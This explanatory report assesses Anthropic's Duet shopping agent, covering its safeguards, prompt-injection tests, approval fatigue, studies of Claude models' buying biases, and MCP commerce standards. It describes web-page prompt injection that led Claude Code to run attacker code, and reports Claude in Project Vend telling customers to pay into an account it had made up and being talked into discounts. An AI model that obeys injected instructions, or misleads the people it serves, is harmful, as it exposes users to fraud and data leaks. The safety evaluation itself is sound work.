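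The best published result comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, using versions of Claude Code available in July 2026. The testers wrote 72 scenarios in which a successful attack would have caused harm such as financial fraud or a leak of sensitive data, and ran each one ten times. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, the average success rate was only 0.09%. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from the models' own resistance rather than from the classifier.

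None of the 720 attack attempts succeeded, which is a strong result, but it doesn't mean the risk is zero. The testers ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, which reveals less than 720 different attacks would. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the usual statistical rule of thumb rules out only success rates above about 4%. The testers had also tuned the attacks to an older model, Opus 4.7, whereas a serious attacker would tune them to the current one. The test didn't cover Opus 5.5 or Duet's own browser.

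Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reports that a researcher who attacked Claude Code directly had more success, getting it to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts, starting from a request to summarise a web page. Anthropic responded that the behaviour was as designed. Neither result transfers directly to Duet, but the gap between 0% and 80% is a reason not to rely on any single test.

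Anthropic has been more cautious with its other browser agent, Claude in Chrome. The permissions guide for that agent lists purchases and new accounts among the things Claude may not do, whatever permissions the user has set. Duet may do both with approval. In another version of the guide, which covers auto mode, Anthropic advises people to "stay close and review what Claude does" when money is involved, or to consider going back to manual approval. Duet's users can't follow the first half of that advice because they can't see its browser, so they have to rely more on the approval request.

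Anthropic doesn't promise complete protection in either product. It warns users of Claude in Chrome that "the risk is not zero", because new kinds of attack may appear that its tests didn't cover.

### Limiting the damage

Several of these safeguards are AI models that watch another AI model. The security blog mbgsec (2026) objects that adding more AI won't solve AI's security problems. Anthropic partly agrees, writing that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate". Its answer is containment, or limiting what an agent can do so that a missed attack causes less harm.

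Duet's model never sees the user's passwords, browser cookies or sign-in tokens, so an attacker who gained complete control of it would still have no password to steal. When Duet uses a connected app, it works with a placeholder, and a separate service outside its virtual machine adds the real token as the request goes out. The browser runs on another machine, and Duet can control it only through a fixed set of commands, such as opening a page, clicking and typing. Duet gets back the page's text and any downloaded files, but not the site's code or cookies.

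However, that attacker might not need a password. If Duet is already signed in to a shop, a hijacked Duet could use the account, for instance to look through old orders or change a delivery address. Isolation doesn't prevent this, so it would be up to the classifier and the user to detect it.

According to the iThome summary, the one-time card that Duet gets from a wallet such as Link works only for the approved shop and amount. If so, a charge above the approved amount should fail, though Stripe's own instructions leave this unclear.

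Pogorelec reports that attackers could still trick people into giving away their passwords by imitating Duet's password form. Anthropic advises users that real requests appear only during a sign-in they started themselves. It also plans to support the password manager 1Password, so that users can approve a sign-in without typing anything.

### Keeping private information private

An agent that reads someone's email and fills in forms for them can easily reveal too much. A shop might ask for a tax number it doesn't need, or someone might send a message to extract bank details. To prevent such leaks, Anthropic added a new classifier and a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) for Duet. The classifier checks outgoing messages and files that Duet uploads in its browser.

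Anthropic has sorted private information into levels. Duet should never share information in the strictest level, which covers login details, full card numbers, bank account numbers and government identity numbers. It needs the user's explicit consent to share other information, such as health and financial details. If the classifier blocks a message, Duet can remove the sensitive part and submit the new version for approval.

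Consent is probably the weak point here, because an instruction to send the information can count as consent. "Give the supplier whatever they need to open our account" is harder to interpret than "Send the accountant last month's bank statement", and the supplier's form may ask for a lot. Anthropic says that during the preview the checks may miss sensitive information or stop harmless messages.

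The new classifier also doesn't check whether a purchase is sensible. It wouldn't stop Duet from ordering the wrong printer from the wrong shop if the order revealed nothing private.

### Do people read the requests?

Approval works only if people read what they approve. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests in Anthropic's March figures and 97% in its August figures. Most of those requests probably should have been approved, so the rates alone don't prove that users were careless.

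An Anthropic experiment suggests that people often miss dangerous permission requests. The company hired 1,053 testers for programming sessions and, partway through each one, replaced a single permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

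Duet's users may do better than that. A café owner is spending real money, while the testers worked in an artificial environment where a wrong answer had no consequences for them. A $640 charge is also easier to judge than a line of code. A small business might place only a handful of orders a week, whereas Claude Code can ask a programmer dozens or even hundreds of questions a day. But payment requests may arrive among many others, about emails and deletions, and the owner may get used to tapping "approve" on all of them.

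Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025), which predates Duet, sets out five general principles for agents: human control, transparency, alignment with people's values and expectations, privacy, and security. Human control matters most before high-stakes decisions. In Anthropic's example, if an agent finds that a business is overspending on software, a person should approve before the agent cancels any subscriptions.

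The 2026 follow-up, *Trustworthy agents in practice*, addresses fatigue. Anthropic lets users set permissions by type of action, so that Claude can, for example, read a calendar freely but has to ask before it sends an invitation. The company accepts that people sometimes tune out repeated requests on tasks with dozens of steps. Claude Code therefore has a mode in which Claude presents a whole plan for approval at the start, instead of asking about each step. There is some evidence that this helps, because Claude Code's users reject 39% of proposed plans and only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that gap may be due to plans giving people more to disagree with.

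Anthropic tries to have Duet ask only about sensitive actions. It worries that "too many requests teach people to tap through them" and says it will keep adjusting the balance. Payments always need approval, so Anthropic has little room to reduce those requests, but it could make each one more informative. A request that shows the item, the seller, the full total and the delivery date would be more like a plan than a permission prompt, and people might give it as much attention as they give a plan. There is no public figure for how many payment requests Duet's users approve, or how long they look at them.

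### Outside tests and reported incidents

Anthropic's red teams, which attack a product to find its weaknesses, and an outside security firm have tested Duet. According to the iThome summary, the firm had access to the source code, which helps testers find flaws that are hard to spot from outside. Anthropic also tested Duet on ordinary tasks, tasks with injected instructions and tasks designed to make it exceed its authority. The summary doesn't give results for any of these tests.

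Follow-up tests of the cloud browser and the sign-in form were still under way on 26 October. Duet sometimes needs both to place an order, so the first people off the waitlist may have used them before the testers had finished.

Duet is also part of Anthropic's bug bounty, a public scheme that invites outside researchers to report flaws. Anthropic says its programmes on HackerOne cover weaknesses in its classifiers as well as ordinary security holes. Researchers might find a way around the approval request, but they wouldn't report a badly chosen printer as a security flaw. The waitlist also limits how many researchers can try Duet.

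As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of an attack on Duet, an unwanted purchase by it, or an independent test of its safeguards. This is weak evidence of safety, because the preview is small and only a few weeks old, and a user who got a slightly worse product than they could have might never find out.

The closest reported problem is in software built around MCP, the standard behind most connectors. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in this software. Developers had released fixes for five flaws that the firm had made public, but many of those it had disclosed privately were still unfixed on 25 November. The findings aren't about Duet, and the researchers didn't report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. The flaws could still affect Duet's users, because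 Anthropic's checks apply to what Duet does and can't fix a connector that another company has built badly.

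## How well do Claude and similar models buy?

Claude models can find products, agree on prices and complete trades, but in tests they have missed better offers and let a seller's wording or the order of a list influence their choices. Such poor purchases could still pass Duet's checks.

None of the studies below tested Duet. They cover Claude models from Sonnet 3.7, which ran a shop in early 2025, to Sonnet 4.6, which researchers tested in July 2026. Duet runs on the newer Opus 5.5, so the 2025 results are mainly useful as examples of what can go wrong.

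### Project Vend: Claude runs a shop

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were nearly all Anthropic staff. It ordered stock by email from Andon Labs, which posed as wholesalers.

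The shop lost money, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. Claude was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It was much worse at telling a good deal from a bad one. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online, but Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. After a joke order for a tungsten cube made metal cubes popular with customers, Claude quoted prices without looking up its costs. Its steepest loss came from buying a large batch of cubes and pricing them below what it had paid. For a while it also told customers to send money to an account it had made up.

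Staff also talked Claude into giving discounts and free goods. One employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when almost every customer was staff. Claude agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

The shop did better in a second phase, described in *Project Vend: Phase two* (Anthropic, December 2025). Claude Sonnet 4 ran it at first, then Sonnet 4.5, and losing weeks became rare. Claude could now see what it had paid for each item and use a browser to check prices and delivery times. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claude to research the price and delivery time before quoting either. The prices it quoted were higher and the delivery times longer, but both were more realistic.

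Anthropic also gave Claude an AI manager, with less success. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager tripled refunds, doubled store credits and approved about eight lenient requests for each one it refused. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. If that holds for shopping, an agent asked to double-check its own purchase may not catch many of its mistakes.

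Neither agent objected when an engineer proposed fixing the price of a large onion delivery months ahead, a type of contract that US law has banned since 1958. A staff member had to point out the ban.

Project Vend was mostly a test of selling, and many of its failures began with customers who deliberately pushed Claude. The project also gave Claude less power than Duet has. Even in the second phase, Anthropic gave Claude no means of payment so that it would always check with a person before buying.

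### Project Deal: Claude trades for other people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is closer to what Duet does, because Claude spent people's money on things they would keep. In December 2025, 69 employees each received a $100 budget and spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what price. Claude agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack. Nobody could intervene or approve a deal, and Anthropic says it would not run such agents this way outside an experiment. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

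Anthropic secretly ran three more versions of the market in parallel. In two of the four versions, every agent used Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. This let Anthropic compare what the two models achieved for the same people and goods.

People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, which is around 12% of the average price of about $20. In the most striking case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The averages may overstate Opus's skill at haggling, since the agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have found better opportunities.

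Employees, even those who saw the results of all four markets, showed little sign of noticing a worse deal. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest preference for Opus.

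Asking an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to what buyers paid. One agent, for lack of information, bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Duet might avoid that mistake if it searched the user's email and found the old receipt.

Most online shops sell at fixed prices, so the gap between the prices Opus and Haiku negotiate matters less for ordinary orders than for a supplier's quote. At these shops, the agent's main job is to choose the right listing.

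### What a sales phrase is worth

The newest of the independent tests measures how much extra a model will accept for a product because of one sentence in its description. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, tested models from several companies, including Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. One of their comparisons worked like this:

1. The researchers described two pairs of headphones with the same features. Both cost $129.99 and had a rating of 4.4 from 4,400 buyers.
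2. They added a sentence to one description: "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers."
3. They asked the model which pair it would recommend to a customer. It could answer only "Left" or "Right".
4. They asked 24 times, changing which pair had the sentence and which side it was on. A habit of choosing the left-hand product would therefore cancel out.
5. They raised the price of the pair with the sentence in steps, from 2% to 26%, and asked another 24 times at each step.
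6. They looked for the price at which the model chose that pair only half the time.

The researchers repeated this with five other pairs of products and combined the results. They ran the fullest set of tests on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the "best-selling" headphones in all 144 trials. It chose them only half the time once they cost 12.9% more, or about $17 on a $130 pair.

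At equal prices, GPT-4o also nearly always chose headphones whose description mentioned a printed serial number, which gives a buyer little reason to choose them. That preference disappeared when those headphones cost about 2% more. Without the price increases, the two sentences would have seemed equally persuasive.

The table shows the premium at which each model was evenly split:

| Sentence in the description | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
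|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Best-selling, over 10,000 customers | 1.8% | 9.8% | 12.9% |
| Number one, over 100,000 customers | 8.0% | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 1.6% | 4.0% | 19.8% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | None | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 7.6% | 9.3% | 22.3% |

Sonnet 4.6 was much harder to influence than GPT-4o. On a $130 pair of headphones, the claim about 10,000 customers offset a price difference of a little over $2, and the claim about 100,000 offset about $10. The warning about low stock made Sonnet less likely to choose the headphones that carried it, and it picked them only 19% of the time at equal prices.

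Haiku's figures are higher partly because it was less sensitive to price. When two products were identical except for price and neither had a sales phrase, Haiku chose the one that cost 10% more in 18% of trials, compared with 1% for Sonnet.

Accepting a premium can be reasonable. If 100,000 people really bought the headphones, that is some evidence that they are good, and a sensible person might pay a little extra. The premium in the last row of the table is harder to defend, because both descriptions stated the same fact. The competing product's description said that one in ten buyers returns it, and Sonnet was willing to recommend the product with the more flattering wording at up to about 7% more.

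The percentages are rough because Buecheler and colleagues used only six pairs of products per category, and some of GPT-4o's figures changed by several points when they reworded the question. They also treated every sales phrase as true, but real sellers can lie.

### Position, labels and ratings

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a mock shop that looked more like a real one. Each model saw eight products in two rows of four and had to put one in the cart. The products ranged from toothpaste to washing machines. The researchers randomly changed the positions, labels, prices and ratings to estimate the effect of each separately.

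A product's position on the page had a large effect on Sonnet 4's choices. If all eight products were otherwise identical, it would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time, but about five times as often if that product moved to the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 was more likely to choose products in the left-hand column, so no single position was best for every model.

Labels and ratings mattered too. For a product that Sonnet 4 would otherwise choose 10% of the time, the study's estimates imply these changes:

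| Change to the listing | New chance of selection |
|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% |
| Price 10% lower | About 11.6% |
| Rating 0.1 points higher | 15.4% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% |

The shop's own recommendation therefore helped a product far more than a 10% price cut did. This is a concern for buyers, because a shop may have its own reasons for recommending something. The low response to "Sponsored" is more reassuring, but sellers often pay for a better position along with the label, and that position could more than offset the low response to the label.

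Sonnet 4 also made simpler mistakes. When one product was rated 0.1 points higher than otherwise identical alternatives, the model failed to choose it 28.7% of the time. It did much better with explicit instructions, and almost never went wrong when they specified a budget, a colour or a brand.

Instructions were less effective against position bias. Telling the models to ignore position barely helped. Telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by "Overall Pick", but some of the position effect remained. That effect also remained when the models got a ranked list of product data instead of a web page, so an agent that shops through a connector could have the same problem as one using a browser.

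Sellers may learn to take advantage of this. Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying model, without inventing features. Sonnet 4 then chose the products with rewritten descriptions 2.7 percentage points more often on average, and 15.4 points more often for toilet paper. Three-quarters of the rewrites across all three models had no statistically significant effect, so rewriting descriptions isn't yet a dependable sales technique.

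A new version of a model can change these preferences completely. One update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its favourite row from the bottom to the top. Sonnet 4's preferences are therefore weak evidence of which position Opus 5.5 would favour.

The 2026 headphone study suggests that position still matters, but perhaps less. Every model tested favoured the first of two identical products. For the models that were highly sensitive to price, including Sonnet 4.6, being first was worth at most 3.2% of the price. For Sonnet 4 in the mock shop, moving up a row was worth roughly a doubling of the price. The tests are too different to compare directly, but a small discount would probably overcome Sonnet 4.6's bias.

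### Choosing among sellers

An agent may also have to decide which businesses to contact and when to stop looking. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The customers' AI agents searched for restaurants or contractors, asked the businesses' agents questions, and accepted and paid for offers.

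The researchers scored each purchase by its value to the customer minus the price. An order had value only if it met every requirement, such as the right dish and outdoor seating, and they set that value at twice the average price. If the average meal costs $10, the right meal is worth $20, so a customer who buys it for $9 gains $11. If the restaurant doesn't have the outdoor seating the customer wanted, they lose the $9.

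Agents got worse results when they had more businesses to choose from. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total score for Sonnet 4's customers fell by 65.4%. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they found. The researchers suspect that longer lists led agents to contact less suitable businesses and then accept an early offer from one of them.

All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. In some conditions, Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time. This does no harm if all the offers are the same, but an agent that always takes the first one will miss a cheaper offer that arrives later.

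Sonnet 4.5 did very well on other measures. It showed almost no preference for businesses at the top of the search results, and it resisted nearly all the manipulation that Bansal and colleagues tried, including fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and prompt injection. A model can evidently be hard to trick and still compare offers badly, so Anthropic's strong results against hidden instructions don't show that Duet will find a good price.

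### What this means for someone using Duet

Duet probably chooses better than the 2025 models did, because Sonnet 4.6 already paid close attention to price and resisted most sales phrases. But no comparable figures exist for Opus 5.5, and Duet's instructions and tools could make it choose better or worse than the model would alone.

The task in the product-choice experiments was also unusual, because the models had to choose immediately, from a few short descriptions, with no information about the customer. Duet can visit several shops and may have old emails that show which brand an office buys, but reading more pages also exposes it to more sales text.

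The risk depends on how much the user leaves open. Reordering a particular box of paper takes little judgement, apart from finding a good price. If the user asks for "a good printer", Duet has to decide what matters, and labels, ratings and sales phrases then have the most influence. If Duet accepted an 8% premium on a $300 printer, as Sonnet 4.6 might for a strong enough claim about popularity, the user would pay $24 more than for an equivalent printer.

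The user may be relying on Duet's account of why the printer is a good choice. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants, who chose sponsored e-books substantially more often when an AI promoted them in conversation than when the books appeared as ordinary search placements. There is no evidence that Duet promotes products for sellers, but a confident recommendation could make a user less likely to check the alternatives.

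The experiments suggest that users should specify the size, the features they need and a maximum total price, since even Sonnet 4 followed explicit limits reliably. They can also ask Duet to find three offers and list the full cost of each before choosing one, as Anthropic made its shopkeeper research prices before quoting them. For an expensive order, it's worth looking up the same product at another shop before approving the payment.

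## How does the Model Context Protocol connect an agent to a shop?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives AI agents and shops a common format for requests such as "find letter-size paper" or "place this order". The shop runs an MCP server that offers a set of tools, and the AI application contains an MCP client that calls them. The agent can then search and order without clicking through the shop's web pages.

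MCP covers only part of a purchase. It has no payment method of its own, and a shop can't tell from an MCP request alone whether the customer agreed to the order. Companies have written other standards to fill these gaps.

### The problem MCP solves

Without a shared standard, every AI application needs its own link to every service. Five AI applications and 20 services, such as shops, mailboxes and accounting programs, would need 5 × 20 = 100 links. With MCP, each application needs one client and each service needs one server, so 5 + 20 = 25 implementations are enough.

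The saving grows as more companies join. A 21st service would need five new links without MCP, but only one server with it. Small shops benefit most, because they could hardly afford to build and maintain a separate link for every AI company.

The arithmetic slightly overstates MCP's benefit, because two shops' tools can still differ within a common format. One shop's tool may take a maximum price and another's a price range. An AI model can usually handle such differences by reading the description that comes with each tool, whereas a programmer had to adapt older software.

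### From Anthropic's project to a shared standard

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 (Model Context Protocol, *One Year of MCP*, 2025), and Anthropic's rivals had adopted it by its first anniversary on 25 November 2025. Soria Parra (2025) reports in *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot could all connect to MCP servers, and that about 10,000 servers were active. GitHub attributes this growth largely to MCP's openness, which let GitHub and Microsoft help build it (*MCP joins the Linux Foundation*).

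MCP's software kits had 97 million downloads a month in late 2025. By July 2026, they had more than 400 million a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). These figures show that developers use MCP widely, but they don't measure how many people use it, because automated systems often download the same software repeatedly.

On 9 December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. OpenAI and the payments company Block each contributed a project too.

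The current version of the protocol, 2026-07-28, is the fifth. In earlier versions, a client and a server exchanged opening messages and then kept a session open. Now each request is self-contained, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A large shop can therefore send each request to any free machine, which should help if many agents arrive at once. The project has since moved to two releases a year and plans the next for 30 March 2027, according to *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

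### Who controls MCP now

Anthropic no longer owns MCP, but its employees still have the final say over the standard's technical direction.

The foundation's governing board handles budgets, membership and new projects, and leaves technical decisions to MCP's maintainers, as the Model Context Protocol (2025) project set out at the time of the transfer. The Stack reports that a $200,000 gold membership lets a company nominate someone for a shared seat on the board. The membership can therefore give a company some influence over the budget, but it doesn't include a vote on the standard.

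Two lead maintainers have the most power over the standard. Under Model Context Protocol's governance rules, they can veto any decision by the other maintainers, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers, who vote on proposed changes. One is David Soria Parra, who co-invented MCP at Anthropic. The other is Den Delimarsky, an Anthropic employee who took up the role in April 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

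The Linux Foundation's statement that "no single member can steer things unilaterally" fairly describes the foundation's finances and MCP's trademarks, which the Linux Foundation holds. It is less convincing for the technical work, because two people from one member company can block a change that everyone else wants.

This power has limits. The rules reserve no seats for companies, and maintainers keep their positions if they change employer. The lead maintainers also can't amend the rules alone, because an amendment needs the support of two-thirds of the core maintainers and the Linux Foundation's approval. The core group has eight members if it includes the two leads, so they would have to persuade at least four of the other six. But the leads can replace those six, which weakens this check.

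One of the six is Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon Web Services. Amazon therefore has an employee helping to steer the standard while it keeps outside agents away from its shop.

MCP has an open licence, so Walmart or OpenAI can build on it without asking or paying Anthropic. A company that disliked the standard's direction could develop its own version, but it would lose compatibility with everyone else, which is MCP's main benefit.

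### What happens in an exchange

The AI model doesn't contact the shop directly. It chooses a tool, and the client sends the request and returns the answer to the model. A typical exchange has five steps:

1. **Connection.** The user adds the shop's server to the AI application, usually by picking it from a directory. Every request then includes the MCP version, the client's name and the features it supports.
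2. **Authorisation.** The user signs in with the shop and agrees to give the application access. The application receives a token, a temporary key that works only with that server.
3. **Listing.** The client asks which tools the server has. The server returns each tool's name, a description and the details it needs, such as a product number and a quantity.
4. **Call.** The model picks a tool and fills in the details, and the client sends the call.
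5. **Result.** The server returns text or labelled data, such as a price or an order number. If something is wrong, it returns an error.

The sign-in step uses OAuth, the system behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". OAuth keeps the agent from ever holding the user's password, as WorkOS (2026), a company that sells sign-in software, explains.

A shop can put off the login until the agent needs it. Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing*, part of its developer guide, gives the example of a shop that lets anyone search its catalogue but requires a login to see past orders. When Claude calls a tool that needs a login, the user sees a "Connect" card in the conversation. After the user logs in, Claude repeats the call and carries on.

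The list of tools can also depend on what the customer has allowed. If a customer lets an agent search but not buy, the shop can leave the ordering tool off the list. This is safer than relying on the agent not to use it.

Errors are more useful to an agent if they explain the problem. For example, a server might report that a delivery date is in the past, so the model can try a later one. A request in the wrong format produces a more technical error, which the model is less likely to be able to fix.

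MCP's rules recommend, but don't require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. Duet's approval step for payments is therefore Anthropic's own policy. Another company could build an agent that follows MCP and buys things without asking.

### An invented order

Walmart doesn't appear to have published its gateway's tool names, so the shop, tools and prices in this example are invented. An office manager asks an agent for two boxes of letter-size paper at no more than $20 each. The agent has already connected to the shop and signed in.

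| Tool | What the agent sends | What the shop returns |
|---|---|---|
| `search_products` | "Letter-size printer paper", maximum $20 | Three products; the cheapest is item P-204 at $14.80 |
| `create_basket` | No details | Basket B-731, which expires after 24 hours |
| `add_item` | Basket B-731, item P-204, quantity 2 | Subtotal of $29.60 |
| `get_total` | Basket B-731, delivery address | $34.10 including $4.50 for shipping; arrives Thursday |
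| `place_order` | Basket B-731, payment token | Order not complete: the buyer must confirm $34.10 |
| `place_order` | The same details and the buyer's confirmation | Order 5582 placed |

The basket steps follow an example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). MCP no longer has sessions, so the shop can't assume that two calls from the same agent belong together, and the agent has to include the basket number each time. If the agent mixed up two baskets, it could order the wrong goods, so it is worth having the shop return the basket's full contents before the agent pays.

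The rules advise shops to check on every call that the customer is allowed to use the basket. Otherwise, someone who guessed the basket number "B-732" could look through another customer's order.

The first attempt to place the order pauses for confirmation, which no longer requires an open connection as of the July 2026 version of the protocol. The server returns a question, the application gets an answer, and the client resends the original call with the answer attached. The database company Supabase plans to use this to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it, and a shop could use it to confirm the final price. With Duet, the user might then have to approve the purchase twice, once for Anthropic and once for the shop.

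An agent that resends a call risks placing a duplicate order. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* cites US National Security Agency guidance warning that MCP doesn't itself prevent such duplicates. The shop has to recognise the repeated request, as Shopify requires for Shop Pay.

### MCP compared with browser use

MCP should usually be faster and more reliable than a browser for the same order, although no public test appears to compare the two with Duet. Walmart makes this case for its own gateway, saying that its customer site can be slow and error-prone for automated programs, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026). Walmart has an interest in moving agents to a channel it controls, but the claim is plausible.

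The invented order took six calls. In a browser, the agent might have to close a pop-up, search, scroll through the results, open a product, choose the quantity and go through several checkout pages.

More steps take longer and create more chances for mistakes. If an agent got each step right 99% of the time and never corrected an error, it would finish six steps without a mistake about 94% of the time, but 30 steps only about 74% of the time. Real agents notice and fix some of their errors, so the gap would probably be smaller.

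Agents also make different mistakes in a browser than they do through MCP. In a browser, an agent may read a crossed-out price as the current one or miss a box that adds a warranty. Through MCP, the shop sends the agent the price as a labelled figure, but the agent can do only what the shop's tools allow. If there is no tool for entering a discount code, the customer pays full price.

MCP doesn't make an agent better at judging products. The agent can still show position bias, favoring products because of where they appear in a list of results, and the shop's server sets the order of that list.

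An MCP request also includes the client's name, so the shop knows that software sent it and can usually tell which application. The name isn't proof, because a dishonest client could give another client's name. For Claude's connectors, the shop can also check whether a request comes from the internet addresses that Anthropic publishes.

A browser agent is harder to recognise because it loads the same pages as a human customer, but the shop can still record which products it looks at and for how long. With MCP, the shop receives the agent's searches and tool calls instead. It may learn more from these about what the customer wants, especially if the agent passes on a detailed request, but it has no page where it can show adverts or tempting extras.

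Customers may be able to reveal less to an agent through MCP than through a browser. *Walmart впроваджує агентську комерцію, запускаючи власний Agent Gateway* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the launch, cites Walmart as saying that its gateway will help people buy their usual brands without giving the agent their purchase history. The server could presumably look up the usual brand and return only that product, whereas an agent signed in to the customer's account in a browser could open the entire order history.

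### What MCP leaves open

An MCP server can require a payment token, as the invented shop's did, but MCP doesn't specify the token's format or who issues it. If every shop chose its own format and issuer, AI companies would again have to build a separate payment integration for each one.

Consent is harder for the shop to verify. When a customer signs in, the shop learns that they gave the application access to their account, but not that they wanted these two boxes at $34.10. Even the confirmation in the last step of the example comes from the application, so the shop has to trust that a person gave it. That could matter in a dispute over who should pay for a mistaken order.

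MCP also does little to establish an agent's identity. Under the current authorisation rules, a client can identify itself with a web address where its maker publishes details about it, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) project recommends. This helps a shop check which company's application is asking for access, but doesn't show whether a person is watching or the agent is following a routine set up weeks ago.

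PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) reports that each retailer decides whether and how to let agents in. A shop can run an MCP server and still refuse connections from any application it hasn't approved.

### The standards that fill the gaps

Four other standards deal with parts of this:

| Standard | Main developers | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google and Shopify, with several retailers | Common steps for a checkout |
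| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI and Stripe | Checkout and payment through an AI application |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google, with payment companies | Signed evidence of what the customer authorised |
| WebMCP | Google and Microsoft engineers | Tools inside a web page for browser agents |

UCP can work with MCP, which defines how an agent calls a tool. UCP defines what a shop's checkout tools should do. If the invented shop followed UCP, an agent would already know how to create a checkout, change it and complete it, and could use the same steps at another shop that follows UCP. A shop can offer those steps as MCP tools or as ordinary web requests.

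Shopify's instructions for Shop Pay show how UCP works. The shop publishes a profile at a standard web address, listing the features it supports. When the agent's application makes a request, it includes a link to its own profile, which gives the shop more information than a name alone. The application then creates a checkout, and the shop returns the payment methods it will accept for that order. After the application submits a payment, the shop replies with an order or a request for another step.

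The profiles help when a purchase needs an unusual step, such as an extra security check by the bank. The shop returns a link for the check only if both sides support that feature. Otherwise, it moves the buyer to a different checkout process so the agent isn't left with a step it can't handle.

ACP has a similar purpose. OpenAI and Stripe introduced it in September 2025 with Instant Checkout, which let people complete purchases inside ChatGPT. Payments Dive quotes OpenAI as saying that the first version "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide". OpenAI now lets merchants use their own checkouts and concentrates on helping people find products. Walmart's app in ChatGPT, for instance, takes shoppers to a Walmart environment where they can link their Walmart account, use the company's loyalty programme and pay.

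One standard checkout may not replace all the others, because large retailers have reasons to keep their own, such as loyalty points and delivery options. A common standard may suit smaller shops better, because they have less to lose by giving up their own checkout and can't build a link to every AI application.

AP2 records a customer's consent in digital records called "mandates", which the customer signs cryptographically so that others can detect any later change. The customer can sign the exact basket and price if they are present, or sign instructions in advance if they won't be, such as "buy two boxes of letter-size paper for no more than $40". In the invented order, the shop and the card company could use a mandate for $34.10 to check that the charge matched what the customer had signed.

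A mandate is better evidence of a customer's approval than a confirmation sent by the application. It still can't prove that the customer read the order carefully, and if they signed for the wrong paper by mistake, the mandate would show that they approved it. Broad instructions given in advance are also open to interpretation, because a mandate for "good paper under $40" would cover many poor choices.

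WebMCP is for agents that use a browser. A web page gives the browser a list of tools, such as one that fills in a delivery address, and the agent calls them instead of finding the right boxes on the page. The shop doesn't need a separate MCP server, and the agent can use the customer's existing login on the page. Despite its name, WebMCP is a proposal for web browsers that is separate from MCP.

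Stripe has already used WebMCP to speed up purchases by browser agents, as Mecozzi and Kaliski (2026) describe in *How Stripe is designing Checkout for AI agents*. A payment page is a sensible place to start because one company's checkout appears on many shops' sites, so improving it once helps agents at all of them. Shopify, whose checkouts are now open to browser agents, is in a similar position.

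WebMCP could remove some of the disadvantages of browser use, but only on pages whose owners add the tools. On other pages, an agent still has to read the page and click through it.

### Where Duet uses MCP

Duet uses MCP mainly through its connectors. When it reads an inbox or checks an invoice, it normally goes through an MCP server run by Anthropic or the company that provides the service.

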